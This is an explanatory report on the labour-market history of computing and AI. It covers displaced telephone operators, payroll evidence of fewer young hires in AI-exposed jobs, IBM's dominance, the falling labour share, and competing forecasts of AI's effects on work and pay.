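A government survey in the early 1930s covered 78 women in two cities who had lost their telephone company jobs to dial service. A year later, 18 were working for the company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices. The survey recorded no job for the other 27, about a third of the group. Many of those who had found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

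### Workers in later declining occupations

Most occupations shrink more slowly than telephone operating did. *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2023) measured what Swedish workers lost between 1986 and 2013 when employment in their occupations fell. The average loss was no more than 2 to 5 percent of total earnings, or about 7 to 17 months' pay over 28 years. It came partly from lower pay and partly from unemployment, retraining and fewer years of work. In the 2019 version, which used old employment forecasts to identify declines that workers could not have expected, the lowest earners in each occupation lost considerably more.

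People who lose their jobs are in a worse position than those who keep theirs while their occupation shrinks. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used American job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers wanted, especially computer and software skills, had changed in each occupation. They attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. A laid-off bookkeeper, for example, may find that every bookkeeping vacancy now requires software she has never used, and take a lower-paid job that uses her old skills.

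Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues point out in *Technology and Labor Displacement* that even a technology that makes an occupation more productive can displace workers who lack the new skills it requires. An employer might then prefer a recruit straight from college, in which case existing workers lose and entrants gain. AI seems to have had the opposite effect so far.

### Beginners since ChatGPT

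*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which processes pay for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The paper tracks employment at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divides them into fifths.

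Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Nearly half of the current gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs have disappeared.

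Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

The gap comes mainly from hiring. After 2022, firms hired young workers into exposed jobs at a lower rate. Young workers left these jobs, by choice or through layoffs, less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in other jobs. Offices that installed computers in the 1950s also reduced their staff mostly by not filling vacancies.

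Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, using data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations by whether the user hands a task over or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The gap was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30, with no clear effect above that age. In occupations where people worked with the model more, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

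One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from books and courses than at what they learn on the job. For example, a new accountant knows the rules, but an experienced one also knows which client tends to leave things out. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge, and faster for older workers in occupations that rely on experience. But the pattern for young workers disappears after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs.

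### How solid is the payroll evidence?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They set out three weaknesses themselves.

The first concerns trends before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose relative to the least exposed jobs, gaining 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were over by November 2022, but the other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal after the pandemic can't explain those 17 points, though some other trend that began before ChatGPT still could.

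Education matters more, since exposed occupations employ many graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample it shrank to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for other reasons, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

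The gap was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, at 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial firms, and most of the difference is in education, health care and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average firm, so some beginners may have found exposed jobs at small firms that the payroll data don't cover.

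Other explanations fit less well. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The role of remote work is more disputed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which adjusting for remote work considerably weakens the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis on the payroll data and still found an effect of AI. The results probably differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

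A general slowdown in hiring could also produce such a gap. Roughly a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds leave the age group every year by turning 26, so the group's size depends heavily on new hires. Exposed jobs often need a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) tested whether the pattern is new. It used government records of employment by industry to compare the 20% of industries most exposed to AI with the rest, after two earlier recessions and in recent years. The table shows percentage changes in employment in 21 states. The last row shows how much more young workers' employment fell in exposed industries than in other industries, minus the same difference for older workers.

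| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24, exposed industries | −10 | −23 | −13 |
| Ages 22 to 24, other industries | +6 | −9 | +9 |
| Ages 35 to 44, exposed industries | −7 | −7 | +2 |
| Ages 35 to 44, other industries | −6 | −10 | +7 |
| Relative change for young workers | −15 | −18 | −16 |

Young workers in these industries therefore fell behind by almost the same amount twice before generative AI existed, so the gap alone does not prove that AI caused it. However, there has been no recession since 2022, and in periods without one between 2004 and 2019, the relative change nearly always lay between −8 and +9 percent. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the two earlier episodes but not in the recent one, although they have fallen about 5 percent behind older workers elsewhere.

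Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate, and found almost no gap for 22- to 25-year-olds until the middle of 2025. The gap was about 12 percent from July 2025 to September 2026, but it shrank to 2 percent when they gave every combination of state and occupation equal weight. The evidence for a gap in hiring is fairly good, but its size across the country and how much of it AI caused are much less certain.

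### Evidence from other countries

Studies from other countries also disagree. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI have slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions, according to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Will AI Replace Juniors?* lists Swedish research that found declines among young workers in exposed occupations. But Swedish law gives employers a reason to lay off their newest staff first, so young people could lose most in a downturn even without AI. Meng and Chen note that the Swedish researchers do not treat the age pattern alone as proof that technology caused the declines.

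In France, firms have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in jobs highly exposed to AI, but have also ended fewer of their contracts. Fewer people then get a first job, while the number employed may barely change. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers to their employers' use of AI and found no decline among early-career workers that they could attribute to AI use.

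The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found no distinct fall in junior hiring and no rise in unemployment after the arrival of chatbots. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the OECD and the European Central Bank attribute most of young people's difficulties to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch between their skills and the jobs available. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that people with at least ten years' experience sent 30 percent of applications for entry-level jobs in the United States in May 2026. This competition for the remaining vacancies could reduce beginners' chances, whatever the cause of the slowdown.

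### Why the losses fell on different people

The telephone and payroll studies disagree partly because the 19 percent gap covers only exposed jobs, whereas Feigenbaum and Gross concluded that the next generation did well because it found work in other occupations. Within the operator's job, the dial had much the same effect as AI seems to be having now. It took over local calls and left operators with long-distance, information and emergency calls, which needed more experienced staff. Young, white, American-born women fell from 68 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940.

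Across all kinds of work, the loss to young people looks milder today. In the Current Population Survey, 72.3 percent of 22- to 25-year-olds had a job in the ten months before ChatGPT, compared with 72.0 percent from July 2025 to September 2026. In the payroll data, total employment in this age group fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older group grew.

Incumbents fared differently mainly because employers' need for them fell at different speeds. Attrition spared most clerks in the 1950s, but it works only if people leave at least as fast as the need for them falls. Suppose a telephone exchange had 100 operators, lost 40 percent of them a year and would need only 20 after the conversion. It needed all 100 until then, because someone had to connect the calls. Even if it filled every vacancy in the final two years with temporary staff, 36 permanent operators would remain and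 16 would have to go. These would probably include many women who wanted a career there, since the others had left. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by only about 3 percent a year since 2022. Normal departures easily cover that, so employers can make the whole adjustment by hiring less.

Experience also protects today's workers more than it protected operators. Once dial telephones arrived, a woman with ten years at the switchboard had a skill that few employers wanted, apart from companies with their own switchboards. An experienced accountant or engineer can still check what an AI system produces and decide what to ask of it. This protection could disappear as AI improves. Agents that can do a beginner's tasks today may later do a senior colleague's, leaving that colleague in the operators' position with fewer years left to learn something else.

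How well beginners do depends on whether other entry-level jobs are growing. The dial telephone removed about 1.5 percent of young working women's jobs in a city, and typing and restaurant work were growing nearby. In the payroll sample, jobs exposed to AI made up 57 percent of employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, so an 11 percent fall in those jobs removed about 6 percent of all jobs held by that age group. Exposed jobs make up a larger share of the sample than of national employment, and AI may not have caused the entire fall. Even so, other occupations have had to take in a much larger share of young workers than they did after the dial telephone, and in every city at the same time.

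Growth in less exposed jobs has made up for most of this, but the new jobs may not suit the people who need them. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35 percent graduates. A graduate who takes one of these jobs instead of becoming a junior analyst still counts as employed, just as teenagers did when they waited tables instead of working as telephone operators. The employment rate doesn't record the lower pay or the loss of the training that turns beginners into experienced workers. It will take years of earnings records to show how much these graduates lose in earnings.

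## How much of the gain went to owners, computer makers and customers?

IBM gained more than any other company from the first decades of electronic computing. Univac installed the first standard commercial computer in the United States, at the Census Bureau in 1951, but by the mid-1950s IBM had most of the American market. According to Haigh's *Computing the American Way*, IBM stayed dominant for several decades. In the 1960s people jokingly called its competitors, including General Electric, Honeywell and Univac's parent company, the Seven Dwarves.

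### How IBM got ahead

IBM already had the customers, because it was the leading maker of the punched-card machines that large offices used. Its punched-card business had grown with federal demand. The federal government accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of IBM's revenue between 1930 and 1932, but the Social Security Act of 1935 created a huge new market, because officials had to keep records for the pension scheme and issue its cheques. By 1937 IBM had supplied social security offices with more than 400 tabulators and 1,200 keypunches. Employers also had to keep records of wages and hours, which helped to make payroll a standard job for the machines. IBM's revenue more than doubled between 1935 and 1940.

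Some of this money came from customers who had little choice. In 1932 the Justice Department accused IBM and its rival Remington Rand of illegally forcing users of their machines to buy overpriced cards, and it won in the Supreme Court in 1936. IBM's staff shared in the gains. In the 1930s IBM raised wages and introduced a pension scheme and health insurance, while many companies were cutting such benefits. Thomas Watson, who ran the company, was the highest-paid man in America in 1934.

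Two companies founded in 1957, Digital Equipment and Control Data, did well by making computers much smaller or much more powerful than IBM's. The personal computer weakened IBM more than they did. IBM bought the processor for its 1981 PC from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both could also sell to makers of compatible machines. Most of those makers depended on Intel and Microsoft but competed with each other on price, so the two suppliers took much of the profit. In 1992 IBM lost almost $5 billion.

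### A trillionfold fall in price

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured what customers paid for calculation from the nineteenth century to 2006. The unit is roughly what a person can calculate by hand in one second. A million units done by hand took about 278 hours and cost around $500 in 2006 prices. By 2006 they cost about $0.00000000006, a fall of about seven-trillionfold. At that price, a dollar bought calculations that would have taken one person more than 500 million years.

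Almost all of the fall in the price of calculation came after the Second World War. Before the war, calculation became cheaper at about the pace of improvement in the rest of the economy. The price fell about 31 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 47 percent a year after 1980. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly this century, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

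Competition passed much of this saving on to customers. Suppose the billing office from the first section works for other companies and charges 25 cents a bill, which just covers its costs. A computer cuts its cost to just under 19 cents a bill. As long as no other office has a computer, it can keep charging 25 cents and keep the difference. Once a rival rents the same machine, the rival can charge 24 cents and take the first office's customers. Each office can then win customers by undercutting the other, so the price falls until it is close to 19 cents. Customers now get nearly the whole saving, and both offices need the computer to stay in business.

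Competition between computer makers pushes down the price of the machine in the same way. It lowers prices less when customers can't easily switch, for example because their programs run on only one maker's computers.

Customers gained proportionally less than the trillionfold fall in price, partly because they had to buy more than a processor. In late 2005 the processor in one Dell computer cost $218, but the whole computer cost $809, and the other parts were getting cheaper more slowly. Each extra calculation is also worth less than the one before. A company with 2,000 employees needs a fixed amount of arithmetic for its payroll, and once that costs almost nothing, faster computers save it almost nothing more.

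### Computers without productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour of work grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, while offices were filling up with computers. Growth then rose to about 3 percent a year until 2004. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5 percent growth and in 23 years at 3 percent.

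The revival did not last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Coyle and Hampton's result makes it hard to blame this on slower progress in computing, because productivity growth slowed about ten years before the fall in computing costs did.

The Bennett School (2023) summarises economists' explanations for the weak figures. Some expect the benefits to arrive once firms have reorganised, as Osterman's study of clerks suggested. Robert Gordon and Nicholas Bloom think that innovation has become less productive. Others suspect that the statistics are inaccurate. If official price indexes understate how fast computers got cheaper, they also understate how much computing firms bought, and so how much the economy produced. Nordhaus's prices fell much faster than the official ones.

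Replacing workers with computers may simply not have saved very much. Restrepo (2025), in *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, estimated that the average American worker lost 15 percent of their 1980 tasks to computer-powered machines by 2016. If a machine does a task 30 percent more cheaply, the total saving is at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5 percent of costs. Restrepo put the gain in productivity, counting capital as well as labour, at about 4 percent over the 36 years, or roughly 0.1 percent a year, which is too small to stand out in the statistics. The estimate leaves out the new products that computers made possible.

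Timing also affected who gained. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that a handful of companies invested early in the 1990s and took the first gains, and that wages grew after cheaper software spread through the economy.

### The share paid to workers

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. The rest goes to owners of companies, land and other capital. S&P Global (2026), using Bureau of Labor Statistics data for American businesses outside farming, reports that labour's share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, 61.7 percent in the 1990s and 55.5 percent since 2020. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If workers had received their average 1980s share of that quarter's output, they would have received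 about 18 percent more.

When the labour share falls, owners do not necessarily keep all the difference as profit. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) uses a wider measure, the income of the whole economy. Between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025, employees' share of that income fell from 58 to 51.4 percent, while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent. The rise in profits equalled about two-thirds of the fall in employees' share.

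Some of the rest pays for replacing equipment. Computers and software wear out or go out of date sooner than buildings, so a country that uses more of them spends more of its income on replacements. In Restrepo's model, computer automation raised total output by 20 percent and average pay by 6 percent between 1980 and 2016, so labour's share fell. The model is an extreme case because it assumes that firms can always get more machines at the same cost, and the owners' extra income only covers that cost. Owners make a lasting profit only if something stops competitors from buying the same machines and cutting prices.

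### Automation, dominant firms or measurement?

*Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) found that labour's share of income has fallen by about 6 percentage points worldwide since 1980. It fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, including India and France, and in 16 of 20 American industries. Causes particular to one country, such as American labour law, are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation. Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible cause but says economists have not reached a consensus.

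Automation lowers labour's share directly, as it did in the billing office. *The Decline of the Labor Share*, a statistical study of four possible causes, found automation to be the main one in the United States. It also found that higher markups (the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more) had been important in the last 20 years.

A dominant firm can reduce labour's share without replacing any workers. Suppose it sells a product for $100 and pays $60 of that in wages. If it has so few competitors that it can raise the price to $110 without losing many customers, wages fall from 60 to about 55 percent of its sales. One well-known study estimated that average American markups rose from about 20 to 60 percent over 40 years. Karabarbounis thinks markups rose, but by less than that. In earlier work with Brent Neiman, he attributed about half of the worldwide fall in labour's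 share to markups and half to cheaper capital goods, such as computers.

The effects of market dominance are hard to separate from those of technology. Large firms pay a smaller share of their income to workers than small firms do, and their part of the economy has grown. They may have grown by limiting competition, or because they had better machines and lower prices. Computers may have helped create some dominant firms, because a firm that spends heavily on software can spread the cost over more sales as it grows.

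The measured fall in labour's share depends partly on how statisticians treat the self-employed. A self-employed driver earns money both for driving and for providing the car, and statisticians have to decide how much of it to count as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees, which gives a fall of about 9 points since 1946. Assuming the same split between labour and capital as in other businesses, and leaving out housing, gives a fall of 4.5 points. Labour's share fell on all six measures that Karabarbounis compared.

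Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls, depending on why the share falls. Hourly pay equals labour's share multiplied by output per hour. A worker who produces $50 an hour and receives 62 percent of it earns $31, while one who produces $70 and receives 53 percent earns $37.10. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share contributed about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the technology that reduced the share also raised output. The estimate assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik say that wages should fall too if the share falls because firms use market power. Even where average pay rises, owners gain more, and a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

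### Who has gained from AI so far?

Customers have gained from rapidly falling prices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. The price of computation roughly halved each year after 1980, though the two figures measure different things. A customer who always moves to the newest AI model may not spend less.

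Chip and server makers have already received large sums. American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached a rate of $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. Factories outside the United States made many of these sales. The companies that bought the servers will recover their money only if their own customers pay enough for AI.

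Forecasts and share prices are a different kind of evidence because they reflect expectations about the future. The accounting firm PwC expects $31 trillion of investment in data centres by 2050, but nobody has received that money. If a company earns $10 billion a year and its shares are worth $400 billion, investors would need 40 years of today's profits to get their money back, so they must expect profits to grow. Shareholders who sell at that price receive the gain, and the buyers take on the risk that profits won't grow. Investors in 1951 who expected computers to be profitable would have been right, but they could easily have chosen Univac, which lost its early lead to IBM.

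Profits across the economy are high, but AI explains little of this so far. Roytburg reports that they reached a record 14.9 percent of GDP in the second quarter of 2026. Daco attributes the productivity gains behind these profits mainly to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent after inflation.

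Even the recent fall in labour's share is open to question. In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken points out that the official figure counts customs duties as part of business income, although the government receives them. If a firm produces $100 of output and pays $55 in wages and $3 in duty, labour's share is 55 percent with the duty included and almost 57 percent without it. Customs duties have risen sharply. After removing duties and similar taxes, Prakken found that labour's share fell by about 8 points between 2000 and 2022 but did not fall between ChatGPT's release and early 2026.

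Makridis and Johnston did find an effect in the industries most exposed to AI. They used records covering over 95 percent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 10 percent higher and the total wage bill 4.8 percent higher. Wages make up about 60 percent of output, so for every extra dollar of output workers received:

0.60 × 4.8 ÷ 10 = 0.29, or 29 cents

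The other 71 cents went to owners, who must have spent some of it on software and equipment. The effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this to early business tools such as Copilot, but few firms used those in 2021, so something else, such as the recovery from the pandemic, may explain part of the growth.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculated what might happen by 2030 under different assumptions. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output is 32 percent higher than without AI, and labour's share of output falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total pay would then be about 1 percent lower than without AI (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594), and owners' income about 80 percent higher (0.55 × 1.32 = 0.726, compared with 0.40). Owners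 gain because firms cannot build data centres and machines as fast as demand for them grows. In the long run, more building would bring the return on capital back down, and the gain would go to workers as higher wages.

Korinek and colleagues present these figures as scenarios and do not say how likely they are. Their model assumes perfect competition among firms that sell goods and services, so it leaves out any extra profit a dominant AI company could make by charging more than its costs.

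## What does this history predict about AI, and how far can it be trusted?

Economists agree on much of what computers did but still disagree widely about AI. Forecasts range from dramatic job losses within a few years to modest effects over a decade (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026). In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study). The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reduces the dispute to when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. The history of computers offers a good deal of evidence on job creation but very little on what AI will be able to do.

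### More output, more jobs

In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) based a forecast on textiles, steel and cars, three industries that machines transformed. Employment in each grew while lower prices brought many more sales, and fell once they no longer did. A simple demand model built on this idea reproduces both the rise and the fall. Bessen expects AI to work the same way over the next 10 or 20 years, so the number of jobs in an industry will depend on how much more people buy as its product gets cheaper. In the 2026 article on software developers, Bessen warned that occupations with less elastic demand might lose a substantial number of jobs.

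The model fits industries whose full history Bessen could already see. Anyone applying it to cloth in 1850 would have had to guess how many clothes people would want in 1950, and applying it to legal advice today requires the same kind of guess. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer ten hours and costs the client $2,000, and with AI it takes four hours and costs $800. Lawyers keep their hours only if clients order two and a half times as many memos. Small businesses that now go without advice might order them, but a large company that already gets every memo it needs would not. Fortune (2026) raises this objection about legal memos, financial models and consultants' presentations. If clients already buy most of what they want, fewer people will do the same work with AI.

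Demand for some services may take much longer to reach a limit. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, think higher productivity is unlikely to greatly reduce employment in hospitals and schools. Farm jobs shrank because people can eat only so much, they argue, but people want to live longer and learn more as they get richer.

Whether employment rises or falls also depends on how much the machine saves. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies "so-so" if they replace workers without raising productivity much, as automated checkouts do. Suppose a service takes two hours of work at $50 each, and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5. A machine that does one of the hours for $45 cuts the price from $100 to $95. Customers buy about 8 percent more, but each sale now needs only one hour of human work, so employment falls by 46 percent.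 If the machine does that hour for $5, the price falls to $55, customers buy about two and a half times as much, and employment rises by 23 percent.

Workers in this example are better off with the machine that outperforms them by a wide margin. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them. The example depends on people still doing the other hour.

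The growth in clerical jobs before 1980 also has a rival explanation. Deming and colleagues describe research that links patents to the job titles census officials recorded. It found that between 1940 and 1980, inventions that replaced labour were concentrated in factory work, while clerks were more exposed to inventions that added to what they could do. If that is right, clerical jobs grew partly because the machines of the time gave clerks more to do, and this growth is weaker evidence that cheaper office work creates its own demand.

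### Expert work with less training

Computers also changed who could do a job, as Autor and Thompson's expertise model showed for accounting and inventory clerks. *Beyond Job Displacement* uses this record to argue that AI could open well-paid work to people with less training. The paper's main example is medicine. If AI can diagnose complex conditions from symptoms and test results, nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) could treat patients who now have to see a doctor. Their pay might rise, doctors' pay might fall, and rural areas with few specialists could get better care. The result depends partly on licensing rules, which often keep nurse practitioners from doing this work and which Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to defend.

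The best-known evidence that AI can spread expertise comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who received an AI assistant at different times, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested what to say to customers. Agents who used it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Those with less experience and skill became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The 2023 version of the paper put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 percent.

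Suppose a novice resolves two problems an hour and an expert three. If the novice improves by 34 percent, to almost 2.7, and the expert stays at three, the expert's lead shrinks from 50 percent to about 12. The assistant seems to have passed on the methods of the best agents. *Generative AI in Action*, an experiment with customer-service staff at Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of top performers.

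The support trial measured output, not pay or hiring. If each agent resolves 15 percent more problems, the company can handle as many problems as before with 13 percent fewer agents. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the researchers' view that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by looking for more powerful AI that replaces the labour altogether.

The strongest objection is that work usually pays less when more people can do it, as happened with inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson accept this and apply it to junior software engineers, whose main contribution was the basic code that AI now writes. They predict lower starting pay in software, and possibly more jobs as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field.

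So far the evidence points the other way. Firms that bought GitHub's AI assistant hired fewer junior engineers, and payroll records show fewer young people working in jobs exposed to AI. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mainly changed how many people they employed, while pay had changed little. This may be because AI helps beginners work like more experienced people but also lets experienced workers do without beginners. The support trial could measure only the help to beginners, because every agent in it already had a job.

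The advantage may also be temporary. For a short period in chess and Go, a person working with a computer could beat either one alone, but then the machines became so good that the person added nothing. Autor and Thompson think the same may now be happening in customer service.

### Power over the gains

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that higher productivity alone does not raise wages. Employers choose which machines to build and buy, and workers share the gains when new tasks make them valuable or when they have enough bargaining power to demand a share. Acemoglu and Johnson draw this lesson largely from Britain's Industrial Revolution. Autor and Thompson give a similar account, in which factories wiped out the handloom weavers and frame knitters quite quickly after 1815, but working-class living standards did not begin to rise for five decades. On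 this account, owners and a small group of well-placed workers will take most of the gain from AI unless unions, governments and voters change the terms.

This forecast doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable. Acemoglu expects AI to have only modest effects over the next decade, but a so-so technology can move income from workers to owners even when it adds little to output.

Labour's share of income fell in most large economies despite their very different institutions, which is a difficulty for the theory. Institutions could still have contributed, because unions and trade barriers weakened in many of these countries during the same decades.

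The offices of the 1950s suggest that institutions had more influence over who gained than over how much. Only seven of Weinberg's 20 offices had union contracts, yet the companies laid off just nine people, so growth and turnover probably protected clerks more than bargaining did. But employers chose to give most of the new computer jobs to young men, though nothing about the machines required it.

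Proposals for new institutions differ in what they try to protect. Autor and Thompson suggest "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. A universal basic income needs voters to repeatedly approve the spending, while people who own shares would receive dividends from the machines that replaced them. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, puts full employment first. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he proposes using revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay.

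### A machine that can learn the new jobs

The three forecasts above all assume that people will keep some work that machines can't do. Anton Korinek, whom the Carnegie Endowment lists among "the alarmed", has examined what happens if machines can eventually do all of it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over harder and harder ones. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that people can do. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation advances faster than firms can build the equipment that would keep the remaining workers busy.

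New tasks have created many jobs in the past. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. People had to fill those jobs because no machine could do them. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, employers could give it the new work from the start.

Some forecasters think AI will soon be this capable. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project gave AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such systems might not change jobs right away, since firms would still need time, equipment and permission to use them. They would limit pay, however, because if a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $3, an employer has no reason to pay a person more, unless customers want a human being or the law requires one.

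People have predicted the end of work before, most memorably in the 1960s, and were wrong partly because computers could only follow rules. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about a machine without that limit. Autor and Thompson add that few farmers and factory workers in 1900 could have imagined an economy with millions of software engineers and health technologists. New jobs may likewise appear that nobody can name today, but machines might do them instead of people.

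Some work may stay with people for other reasons. Someone has to decide which problems AI should work on and what it should aim for. Those decisions might not employ many people, though, and Autor and Thompson take seriously the possibility that human labour could lose its scarcity value altogether.

### Well-paid work is now exposed

Office computers needed explicit rules, so they mostly took over the work of clerks, whereas modern AI learns from examples. Autor and Thompson illustrate the difference with medical diagnosis. An older system that used ten variables could get better at weighing those ten, while a modern one can find that an eleventh also matters.

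Exposure to AI therefore tends to rise with pay and education. Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed, and that people with bachelor's or higher degrees were more exposed than those without any qualifications. The reversal is incomplete because clerical work also scores high, so the occupations that computers changed most are exposed again. Machines have also taken over highly skilled work in the past. Before the Industrial Revolution, tailors, clockmakers and wheelwrights spent decades learning trades that factories later made much less valuable.

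Economists disagree about how AI will affect their own jobs. Jason Furman used to lead the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, from recent graduates to established academics. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), Furman sees analysis and writing, much of which junior staff do, as more exposed than meetings, testimony and persuasion. Senior staff do more of the persuading. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, reported that AI tools built for two federal offices had instead helped to increase demand for economists. Both men know the work well, but nobody has tested whether a council of ten could do it.

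### Would that narrow the pay gap?

Even if computers widened inequality by replacing middle-paid clerks, AI won't necessarily narrow it by replacing well-paid professionals. In a hypothetical law firm, lawyers earn $60 an hour and assistants $20, so lawyers earn three times as much. If AI lets assistants do a lot of the lawyers' work, lawyers' pay might fall to $45 and assistants' pay rise to $25, which reduces the ratio to 1.8. If AI instead does the work of junior lawyers, who then compete for the assistants' jobs, assistants' pay might fall to $18 while the remaining senior lawyers earn $70, almost four times as much. The pay gap narrows in the first case and widens in the second, although lawyers' work is highly exposed to AI in both.

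Young graduates may already be moving down in this way. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points at first and their earnings by 13 percent. Part of the loss in earnings came from moves to lower-paying industries.

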